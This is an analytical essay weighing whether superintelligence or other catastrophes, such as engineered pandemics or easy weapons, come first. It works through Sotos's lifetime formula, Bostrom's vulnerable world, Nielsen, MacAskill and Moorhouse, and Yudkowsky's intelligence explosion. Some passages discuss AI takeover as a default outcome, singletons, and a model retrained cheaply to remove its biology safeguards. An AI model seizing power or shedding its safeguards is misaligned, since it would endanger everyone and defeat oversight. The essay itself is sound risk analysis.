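Let *N* be the number of actors who could each end civilization, and *P* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. An actor refrains for one year with probability 1 − *P*. If the actors are independent of one another, the chance that all of them refrain for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*N* × *y*). The median lifetime of the civilization is the value of *y* at which this chance falls to one half. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

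LD50 = ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

LD50 stands for "lethal duration 50". Sotos adapted it from the pharmacologists' term for the dose that kills half of those who receive it. When *P* is small, the formula is very close to 0.693 / (*N* × *P*), so doubling either *N* or *P* halves the lifetime.

If 3,000 molecular biologists could each end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year, civilization's median lifetime would be 0.693 / 0.003, or 231 years. Sotos first assumed that a superintelligence would have the same annual chance of doing so as each biologist. Adding it to the 3,000 biologists shortens the median lifetime by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos concluded that the first superintelligence might matter no more than one extra biologist.

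Part of the drop from 28 days to seven hours comes from measuring the damage in lost time. The extra actor adds almost the same annual risk in both worlds, about one in a million, but less time is lost in the second because that civilization has much less time left.

The assumption of an equal *P* matters more, because people who worry about superintelligence think it would be far more dangerous than a typical biologist. Sotos knew this and tried a much higher figure. He took a 2008 expert survey's estimate of a 5% chance over the whole period to 2100 and generously treated it as the chance for each year. A superintelligence with *P* = 5% is 50,000 times as dangerous as one of his biologists, so its arrival is equivalent to giving 50,000 more people the power to end civilization. Sotos said that a world with 50,000 such people was both closer and more probable than software that wants to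 kill everyone.

He did not calculate the median lifetime with this more hostile machine. The table gives it for three values of *N*, with *P* set at one in a million for each person.

| People able to end civilization | Median lifetime without superintelligence | Loss from one more equal actor | Median lifetime with a superintelligence at 5% a year | Chance of lasting ten years without superintelligence |
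|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years | 97% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | under 7 hours | 8.5 years | 74% |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3 years | 17% |

With 3,000 biologists, the hostile superintelligence seems important, since it cuts the median lifetime from 231 years to 13 and accounts for about 94% of the total annual risk. With 180,000 biologists, it cuts the median only from 3.9 years to 3, but still accounts for more than a fifth of the risk. The two risks are equal when *N* is about 50,000. Sotos's conclusion therefore requires *N* to be well above 50,000, or each person's annual chance of causing a catastrophe to be well above one in a million, a figure he thought was probably too low.

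If a superintelligence were even more dangerous, *N* would hardly matter. If it had a 90% chance of ending civilization each year, the median lifetime would be between three and four months, whether 3,000 or 180,000 people had the same power. Sotos noted in the earlier paper that, in the extreme case where a single capable actor is certain to end civilization, the median lifetime is zero however few others there are.

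### How many people could do it?

The figure of 180,000 is roughly the number of people who published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos used it as a stand-in for the number who know enough to create a civilization-ending plague. He was more careful with the same count in the earlier paper, where he called it a maximum, since some authors publish under more than one name, and wrote that the number of people actually engineering organisms was "certainly far smaller". Creating such a plague would also take far more ability than publishing five articles about genetics.

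He also used less pessimistic numbers there. He thought new inventions might soon give 10,000 people the necessary power, and he combined this with a *P* of one in ten million. This gives a median lifetime of almost 700 years, which a superintelligence at 5% a year would reduce to about 13.

In the later essay he also considered whether money might be the real constraint. In 2021, 2,755 people and families had at least a billion dollars. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization every year, civilization's median lifetime would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15% annual chance, the median would drop to 4.2 years. This example works against the essay's title, because one exceptional actor adds more risk than over 2,700 ordinary ones combined, and those who fear superintelligence expect it to be an exceptional actor.

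The largest figure also fits poorly with recent history. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million annual chance of ending civilization, it would have had only about a 17% chance of surviving any given decade. It has survived for more than ten years since 2015, when Sotos's count ends.

This is evidence against a combined risk that high, but not proof. Suppose someone gave equal odds to there being 180,000 capable people or only 3,000. After ten years without a collapse, the probability of the higher number should fall from 50% to about 15%. Survival is somewhat weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be here to notice if it had happened. That problem is much smaller for collapse, which would leave many people alive. The number of capable people, *N*, could also still rise. Sotos expected better software to increase it by letting less skilled people do what only experts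 can do today.

Sotos also defined an existential threat more broadly than Bostrom did. His definition includes any collapse that costs a civilization most of its technology, such as its ability to send signals to other stars, even if the survivors later recover. If only one collapse in ten were permanent, 180,000 people would pose a risk of permanent collapse of about 1.8% a year, well below 5% for a superintelligence that left no survivors.

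To judge which would come first, we need the calculation only for the years before superintelligence arrives. If it were twenty years away, the chance that people would end civilization first would be about 6% if 3,000 people were capable of it, 45% if 30,000 were and 97% if 180,000 were. So whether another catastrophe is likely to come first depends on numbers that Sotos could only guess at.

### Actors who influence one another

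Sotos assumed that the actors are independent and that *N* and *P* stay constant. But scientists work in teams, and a colleague might notice and report an attempt. A failed attack would lead governments to tighten controls, which would lower everyone's *P*, while a war could raise it. Sotos acknowledged in the earlier paper that both numbers change in practice. He treated defences as reducing *N*, because people whose weapon no longer works drop out of the count.

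A superintelligence would be the least independent actor of all. It might help others build weapons or invent new ones that more people could use, and either would raise *N*. Owners could also run many copies of it, so adding one to *N* may be far too little, though copies of one system would probably share its goals and so tend to all act or all refrain. But it might also develop vaccines quickly or help governments detect an attack in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists better medicine and much more competent governance among the possible results, along with new weapons.

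These effects could easily outweigh the single extra actor in the formula. Suppose a superintelligence has a 5% chance each year of ending civilization itself. In the world with 180,000 capable people, civilization would still last longer on average with the superintelligence if it reduced the risk from everyone else by more than about 29%. With only 3,000 capable people, civilization would last less long on average even if the superintelligence removed the human risk completely. So when *N* is large, as Sotos's argument requires, superintelligence matters a great deal as a possible protector.

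Sotos rejected the idea of rushing to build a benevolent superintelligence to save humanity from its other inventions, calling it "the pinnacle of hubris". The plan may well be reckless, since nobody can be sure the machine would be benevolent. But if the machine could either save civilization or destroy it, that is a reason to think superintelligence is important.

### Does narrow AI have to come first?

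Sotos made another argument about order that does not depend on *N* or *P*. He wrote that a superintelligence must by definition excel in "all domains of interest", and biotechnology is one of them. Very capable biological software is therefore a "mandatory component" of a superintelligence and must exist before it does. If so, people would have the means to cause a biological catastrophe before any superintelligence arrived.

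The quotation leaves out the word "virtually". The definition that Sotos took from Bostrom at the start of the essay requires a superintelligence to outperform humans in *virtually* all domains, and in his own illustration it does so in only 17 of 20. Biology could be one of the other three, although it would be strange to call a machine superintelligent if it was bad at biology.

A deeper problem is that a component doesn't have to exist on its own first. As an AI system's general ability grew, it might become better than people at biology, engineering and persuasion at about the same time, without ever having been narrow biological software. Let *B* be the date on which some software first outperforms people in biology, and *S*, as before, the date of superintelligence. If superintelligence requires outperforming people in biology, *B* is no later than *S*. But *B* may not be much earlier,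 and the software may not be narrow at that point.

As a prediction, the claim is much more plausible. Programs surpassed people at arithmetic and chess, and learned to predict protein structures, without being good at anything else. A company can also sell a useful biological tool without waiting for a system that can do everything. But current language models aren't savants in Sotos's sense, because the same model can write software, translate a letter and answer questions about biology. They aren't superintelligent either, and people can already misuse them.

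Even if capable biological software comes first, people would need time to cause a catastrophe with it. In Sotos's most dangerous world, 180,000 people are capable of ending civilization. With a ten-year gap between the software and superintelligence, the chance that one of them would do so before superintelligence arrived would be about 83%. If an intelligence explosion shortened the gap to a week, the chance would be about 0.3%.

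## The case that superintelligence speeds up other dangers

Some writers expect advanced AI to make other dangers arrive sooner, perhaps by centuries, and to let many more people create them. They agree with Sotos that people could create these dangers without a superintelligence, but reject his claim that superintelligence hardly matters. They also reject the claim that it must come first.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

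The worry that technology could outrun people's ability to govern it applies even without AI. Its best-known form is Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes his opening metaphor, in which inventing things is like drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

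The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Bostrom's exact definition. If technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
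- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves problems of cooperation between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This threshold is well below an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if no black ball ever ended humanity.

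Bostrom illustrated it with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had required only a wire, an electric current and two panes of glass. (In reality, these can't produce one.) Sooner or later somebody would have attacked a city. *Notes*, a reader's summary of the paper, lists the choices a government would then face, such as whether to ban glass, wire or electricity, and what to do with anyone caught with glass. Bostrom concluded that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

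The main protection against nuclear weapons is the scarcity of nuclear material, which states control by treaty. The cost of energy offers little protection. Nielsen calculated that electricity containing as much energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 wholesale, while a large American bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne to develop and build.

The hypothesis doesn't require AI. The inventors in the thought experiment are physicists of the 1930s and 1940s, and the three conditions concern police, treaties and human motives. Superintelligence could itself be a black ball, but the hypothesis could be true even if no one ever built it. Nielsen therefore thinks people should judge the hypothesis on its own merits before considering AI. The definition also gives no date beyond "at some point", so it allows for superintelligence coming first, second or never.

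In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a popular version of the argument, Bostrom's position is that the truth of the hypothesis is an open question, but that nobody should be confident it is false. Nielsen named a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under the three default conditions. He sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses.

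One argument for a friendly world is that if there were an easy route to disaster, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. Nielsen replied that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand a subject can search for the dangerous ones. He imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands under a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium can break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so once their chemists understood this, one person could set much of the planet alight. Their long record of safety would have been weak evidence that they were safe. If understanding is what makes such disasters possible, anything that greatly increases it could bring them closer.

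### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argued that deep understanding of nature is always "dual use", serving both good and harmful purposes. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine, materials and computers, but also to nuclear weapons, and physicists could not have learned only the beneficial parts. He expected that even a superintelligence that remained purely a tool would help people understand the world, and so increase their power to do almost anything, including things that nobody should do.

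Nielsen mainly had in mind a recipe for ruin, a simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable way to cause civilization-ending harm. This is narrower than Bostrom's black ball, which could be expensive and difficult to make. Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen pointed to fire as a partial counterexample to many people's feeling that immense destruction can't be cheap. One person can start a fire for nothing and do billions of dollars of damage.

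In a talk two years later, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) granted the sceptics' point that his real concern was scientific ingenuity being used for destruction, whatever its source. But he thought artificial superintelligence (ASI) would act as a "supercharger". It might quickly uncover recipes for ruin that would otherwise have "taken centuries to discover, or never have been discovered at all".

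The claim that superintelligence must come first partly holds for dangerous recipes that people would not find on their own, or would find only much later. If unaided researchers would need three centuries to find a recipe and superintelligence is thirty years away, superintelligence is necessary in practice. If they would never find it, superintelligence may be strictly necessary, but only if the discovery is beyond human minds. If people could make the discovery but never happened to look in the right place, a luckier laboratory could have made it without superintelligence.

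Few of the dangers that Nielsen named fit this description, and nuclear weapons obviously don't. He wrote that biologists were gradually learning to engineer more dangerous viruses, and that scientists had been working towards mirror bacteria, built from mirror-image molecules, until many of them abandoned the work because of its dangers. Superintelligence would make such projects easier, but people were making progress without it. A nuclear weapon that is truly easy to make is a better candidate for something that would require superintelligence in practice. If there is a way to build one without scarce nuclear material, physicists have either not found it in eighty years or not disclosed it.

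The dangers most likely to require superintelligence in practice are recipes that nobody has thought of, which makes the claim very hard to test. People can describe a danger in detail mostly when they already understand much of what it would take. If other dangers do require superintelligence, nobody can yet say what they are or how likely they are to exist. Nielsen acknowledged a version of this problem. He thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably true, and an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, but neither can prove his case because the question is so far from existing evidence.

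Nielsen's other claim, that superintelligence would put known dangers in more hands, does not depend on undiscovered recipes. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some with scientific training. Its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse and attempted several chemical and biological attacks, which killed dozens of people and harmed thousands but fell far short of their aim. Nielsen feared that superintelligence would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". A group like Aum could have the equivalent of a team of brilliant scientific advisers, and anyone who can run one artificial scientist can run many copies.

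Developers can train an AI to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts that refusals will hold everywhere. A militia, an army or a careless company may want different limits or none, and removing safeguards is much easier than designing them. He cited work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained a publicly available model for a few hundred dollars so that it would help far more with dangerous biology. In his 2023 essay he compared elaborate safety schemes to a soup with 123 ingredients that turns poisonous if the cook gets any one slightly wrong. Even if one developer got every detail right, the world would still depend on many others doing the same.

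### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought estimated how large the speed-up would be, which Nielsen did not do. They concluded that once AI systems can do almost all the thinking that research requires, a century's worth of technological progress will probably take less than a decade. They thought AI was likely to reach that point by 2045, and perhaps by 2035.

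The argument starts with the amount of research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available to run AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it did about ten times as much work as the year before. Together, these trends multiply the effective number of AI workers by about 25 every year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to research. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers, total research effort starts to grow at something like the AI's rate.

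More effort does not produce progress in proportion. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and they tend to find the easier ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a standard economic model to allow for both. If *R* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology, then

growth rate of *A* = α × *R*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

where α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects duplication, and −2.4 reflects the growing difficulty of new ideas. With *R* growing by 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which is close to the historical average.

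To make technology grow ten times as fast, *R* must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40% a year, ten times the present rate, to offset the increasing difficulty of new ideas. Over a decade, the jump and the growth together multiply *R* by about 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or roughly 620. If *R* rises smoothly instead, it must double about once a year, a total increase of roughly a thousandfold.

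That is a huge increase by human standards, but small compared with what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from AI. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer increase the computation used to train new models, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress at the present rate.

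*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates such a pace with a thought experiment. If everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years, physicists would have discovered nuclear fission only about 200 days before the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Human thought would not have sped up to match, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggested imagining the century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

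### The limits of thinking

One objection is that research takes more than thinking. If laboratories become the bottleneck, ten million times as much thought may produce only a little more technology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse addressed the objection with a version of their model in which thinking accounts for 70% of research effort and physical work for the other 30%. If physical work does not grow at all, the required increase in thinking rises from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. They allowed for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario.

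That calculation assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a harsher case in which researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and must wait for experiments that have to be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth to about 20% a year, only a little above the 15% that a tenfold speed-up requires in that version. This estimate also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse conceded that the case "no longer seems clear" when that is included. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments, and rapid progress in AI since 2025 does little to settle that.

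Their other replies support the general forecast more than a forecast about any particular danger. They pointed out that a century of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine made no progress. That is true, but a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself give anyone a new weapon. They also expected AI to choose experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation, including in synthetic biology. This is more relevant to pathogens, though someone would still have to check that the simulations were accurate.

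### How acceleration can change the order

The size of the speed-up in each field matters because AI will probably help researchers before it becomes superintelligent. Nielsen expected models well short of superintelligence to become increasingly powerful aids to discovery. If they do, they could speed up another danger enough that it arrives before superintelligence.

In the earlier example, the hypothetical pathogen is eighty years away for unaided laboratories and superintelligence is thirty years away. If AI makes biological research ten times faster from year 20, the remaining sixty years of work take six, and the pathogen arrives in year 26, four years before superintelligence. If laboratory work limits the speed-up to a factor of two, the remaining work takes thirty years, and the pathogen arrives in year 50, twenty years after superintelligence.

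More generally, count *S* and *D*₀ in years from now, with *D*₀ at the unaided human pace. If AI multiplies the pace of the relevant research by *k* from year *t* onwards, the danger comes first when

*D*₀ < *t* + *k* × (*S* − *t*)

If AI starts to speed up progress towards other dangers in year 20 (*t*), makes it ten times faster (*k*), and superintelligence arrives in year 30 (*S*), then any danger less than 120 years away at the human pace arrives before superintelligence. If AI starts to help only in year 29, that limit falls to 39 years. Other dangers are therefore more likely to come first if there is a long period of very useful AI short of superintelligence, and less likely to if there is a sudden intelligence explosion.

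A claim of practical necessity can be false here even though human researchers alone would have been far too slow. In the example, the pathogen arrives within thirty years only with the help of advanced AI, but that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent. Slow experiments, however, reduce *k* for laboratory sciences and so make it more likely that superintelligence comes first. They weaken the forecast of a century of progress in a decade but strengthen the older argument that software will outpace laboratory work.

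### Which dangers would come early?

MacAskill and Moorhouse listed four highly destructive technologies that rapid progress could bring but did not give each a date. The table shows what they said about each one.

| Technology | How rapid progress would bring it closer | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| New bioweapons | The necessary expertise and resources would fall | Possibly before superintelligence can help |
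| Swarms of insect-sized drones | Small autonomous weapons would become cheap to build in vast numbers | Possibly before superintelligence can help |
| Far larger nuclear arsenals | Automated industry could build many more warheads | No separate date, but dependent on a large industrial expansion |
| Atomically precise manufacturing, a form of molecular nanotechnology | Research would solve problems that now block it | Probably late |

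MacAskill and Moorhouse said that highly destructive technologies, as a group, could arise before there is a superintelligence able to help. They made an exception for nanotechnology, which they expected late enough that most people would gain little by preparing for it now. Larger nuclear arsenals would probably also take time, because robots would first have to build factories and power plants, and people would have to build the early robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought today's arsenals were unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but much larger ones could.

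A challenge that comes "before superintelligence can help" could still come after superintelligence exists. A machine could exist for months while procurement rules kept governments from using it or leaders distrusted its advice. A pathogen released during those months would be one of these early challenges, even though superintelligence had arrived first. The list therefore only partly supports the claim that bioweapons or drones will precede superintelligence.

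AI could also hasten a catastrophe without producing a new weapon. If one nuclear power expected a rival to develop an effective missile defence, it might strike while it still could. A leading power might also go to war to stop a challenger from overtaking it. Either could happen before superintelligence exists, because the fear that a rival will soon gain a decisive advantage is enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that people might use AI to seize power before any AI could seize it alone, because a takeover is easier with help from powerful humans.

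### Can defences keep up?

Faster research would produce protection as well as weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested systems that detect new pathogens early, stockpiles of good protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. They added that richer societies tend to spend more on safety. Nielsen considered this the best reply to his own position. People usually allow an invention, notice its harm and then deal with it, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. He expected this approach to keep working well in the short term.

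He doubted that it would work for much longer, because it depends on problems arriving slowly enough for institutions to respond. A calculation with Bostrom's urn shows why the pace matters. Suppose that one major invention in a thousand is a black ball, that people make ten major inventions a year, and that governments need thirty years to build institutions that can cope with a black ball. The chance of drawing one before governments are ready is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If inventions come ten times as fast but governments don't speed up, the chance rises to about 95%, because people draw ten times as many balls from the same urn in those thirty years. If governments also worked ten times as fast, the chance would still be 26%.

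Governments may well lag. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have caused part of the delay. Even if AI read the trial data in seconds, the notice period would remain unless the government changed the rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect drug development to be among the fields that speed up least, and computational biology to speed up a great deal. If designing a pathogen depends more on computation and testing a vaccine depends more on human trials, the attacker gains more than the defender.

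Society can defend itself against fire, but at great expense. Nielsen cited an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion. Most people there live safely with a danger that anyone can unleash, but only because society spends about five dollars on defence for every dollar of damage and has had thousands of years to learn how. Society might not have time to learn how to defend itself against a much more destructive recipe.

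Nielsen also suggested, more hopefully, that people in 5000 BCE would probably have predicted ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. Instead, later societies developed the rule of law and other institutions that made this power survivable. But he thought it foolish to assume that this would happen quickly enough again.

### Does control of the AI decide everything?

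Many people who fear superintelligence would say that if it escapes human control, the weapons people could have invented with it may not matter. Greg Colbourn made this objection in the discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that AI takeover is the default outcome and outweighs the other challenges, and that MacAskill and Moorhouse had assumed without good grounds that anyone could control a superintelligence. If he is right, the dangers that superintelligence would later help people create are mostly irrelevant, but dangers that arrive before superintelligence still matter.

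Another objection to Nielsen is that a controlled superintelligence could prevent the other dangers. Its makers might give it a principle such as never developing technology that institutions can't handle. People have sometimes foreseen such dangers well in advance, as when Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission, and a superintelligence should be better at foreseeing them. On this view, the essential task is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

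In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen replied that this confuses having control over a superintelligence with being safe from it. He compared alignment to arm strength in an Olympic swimmer, who needs strong arms but will swim badly if they train nothing else. He argued that if superintelligence gives people far more destructive power, civilization is in serious trouble even if humans control the machines, because those humans will want different things.

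He added that alignment research can bring the danger closer. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI safer. It also made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. In the notation above, such work reduces *S*. If the resulting systems also speed up weapons research, the dangers from those weapons will arrive sooner too.

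Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague, raised the hardest case for this position. A single superintelligence, or a single group that controls one, might become a "singleton", powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a rival. Byrnes wrote that "alignment is the goal" in that case, because everything depends on what the singleton wants. Nielsen answered that he had never denied that alignment could be a goal, but he considered it a subsidiary one that companies will pay for anyway because it makes their products better. He also suspected that work on alignment had made a singleton less likely but had brought forward the date when one could appear, and he admitted that the question was "genuinely very complicated".

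His answer is persuasive about where an extra researcher might do most good, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's main point. A singleton could end at least two of Bostrom's default conditions, since it could police everyone and settle disputes between states. Recipes for ruin might then remain undiscovered or unused, but power would be enormously concentrated. If several rival groups have superintelligences, the default conditions persist and Nielsen's argument applies in full. One aligned system would not be enough, because another group's system could still supply the recipe.

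## Is superintelligence a simple step?

Other dangers have less time to arrive first if the last stretch before superintelligence is short. People who expect it to be short often call superintelligence simple, because they think either that the forecast depends on few uncertain premises or that few technical breakthroughs remain.

### Counting the premises

Alexander Kruel, who had pressed the Singularity Institute for its reasoning since 2010, thought the forecast needed too many premises. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) he listed five that must all be true before an AI can improve itself explosively:

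1. Fast, and therefore dangerous, self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default result of creating a general AI.
5. People will develop general AI quickly.

He added four more claims that must be true for the institute to be a good place to donate. It must be able to solve the problem of friendly AI, it must not increase the risk from AI, it must not cause something even worse than extinction, and now must be a sensible time to support it.

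Kruel used antimatter as an example of something physically possible but hopeless in practice. Half a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb, but by his figures it would take two billion years to produce. He also imagined sending a hundred leading scientists and strategists back in time to defeat the Roman Empire. Even with machine guns, they would soon run out of ammunition, because their knowledge is of little use without modern industry. A commenter replied that a fast AI might have thousands of years of thinking time to devise a plan. Another answered that the delay comes from work in the physical world, which extra thinking shortens very little.

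None of the nine premises concerns the order in which existential risks arrive. Kruel came closest under the fifth, where he repeated his point that if AI develops slowly, people will have to face other existential risks in the meantime. He also compared a 60% risk from unfriendly AI with a 10% risk from something else. If people are at least six times as likely to solve the other problem, working on it does at least as much good. This comparison is about where to send money, and its result doesn't depend on which danger arrives first.

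His premises therefore don't settle whether superintelligence comes first. It could come first through decades of steady progress without an intelligence explosion, and a harmless superintelligence would count, just as a dangerous one would. Even if all five premises are true, a pandemic could end civilization a year before the explosion.

### What the arithmetic shows

Kruel called the case for an explosion "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many things must be true at once, but he didn't assign probabilities to his premises. In the earlier illustration, five independent premises that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being true. That chance rises to 59% if each premise is 90% likely and falls to 8% if each is 60% likely. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, you would have to be about 98% sure of each premise.

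However, Kruel's premises are not independent. Anything that is economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. Someone who gives economic feasibility an 80% chance has already allowed for the other two. If the remaining two premises are independent and also have an 80% chance each, the total is 0.8³, or 51%. (Kruel's own formula allows for this, because he wrote down the probability that all the premises hold together and did not multiply them separately.)

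Premises can also be correlated because they share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that intelligence is easy to improve. If it is, each of five premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 65% chance. Every premise still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is now 44%. If the premises were always either all true or all false, the chance that all five are true would be 80%.

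There may also be several routes to superintelligence. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67², or 55%. But real routes overlap. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, the design of chips, or the production of chips. All three require AI that is good at research, so none would work without it. If two routes have five premises each, two of which are shared, and each premise has an 80% chance, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.64 × (1 − 0.488²), or about 49%.

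A commenter under *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* called the contrast a false dichotomy, because logicians can rewrite any such claim as either a set of conditions or a set of alternatives. The number of premises is therefore partly the writer's choice. Kruel could have merged his first three premises into one, or split each into ten, without changing the facts.

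Forecasts that another catastrophe will come first also depend on several premises. For an engineered pandemic to end civilization before superintelligence arrives, somebody must be able to create the pathogen, want to release it, escape detection and overcome the world's defences. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6%. If superintelligence has a 33% chance of arriving in the same period, it is unlikely to arrive in that time, but still much more likely than the pandemic to come first. A long list of premises is therefore a good reason to doubt that superintelligence is near, but to judge which will come first, a forecaster has to examine the other forecasts just as strictly.

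### How the last stretch could be short

The technical argument that superintelligence is a simple step goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

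If he was right, people need to make only the breakthroughs that lead to the first such machine, and machines will make the rest. There could still be hundreds of further advances, so superintelligence would be simple only in that humans would make few of them.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further an AI could improve by reinvesting its improvements in itself, and treated this as an open problem. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. When *k* was below 1, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. When the team pulled out a control rod far enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the level began doubling every two minutes and kept doubling until they shut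 the reactor down 28 minutes later.

For an AI, *k* would be the amount of new improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is constant and below 1, an initial gain of one unit eventually grows to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) units, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing without levelling off until *k* falls below 1. A small technical advance that moved *k* from 0.99 to 1.01 could therefore have an enormous effect, and people might not notice right away that *k* had passed 1.

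Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each further gain of the same size in ability takes exponentially more computation. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish only a little more than one copy would. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1. An AI rewrites its own software or gains control of many more computers, and improves enormously before anyone could build a new chip factory.

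He supported the idea of an intelligence explosion with two observations. Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in our ancestors' intelligence. And although people have reinvested the profits of farming, science and computing, they have never been able to spend them on bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could. The second observation is a good reason to expect AI to grow differently from human economies. The first is weaker evidence about machines, because we may learn little about how hard it is to improve a neural network on a chip from how easily evolution improved ape brains.

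### Many small contributions

The economist Robin Hanson had long disputed this kind of scenario, and a book collects the posts in which he and Yudkowsky debated it. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, no single person or machine contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and human-level AI would not change that. Progress would come mostly from the world economy, because a single self-improving AI would be competing with billions of people and their machines.

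In Yudkowsky's account, Hanson predicted that AI would eventually make the world economy double somewhere between every month and every year. He and Yudkowsky could therefore both expect very rapid change and still disagree about whether a single breakthrough would put one system far ahead of everyone else.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, looks much more like Hanson's picture. The Decoder, a news site, reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of only about 4.4% each. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR also had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimized record, with a budget of up to $10,000 each, but they made only small contributions.

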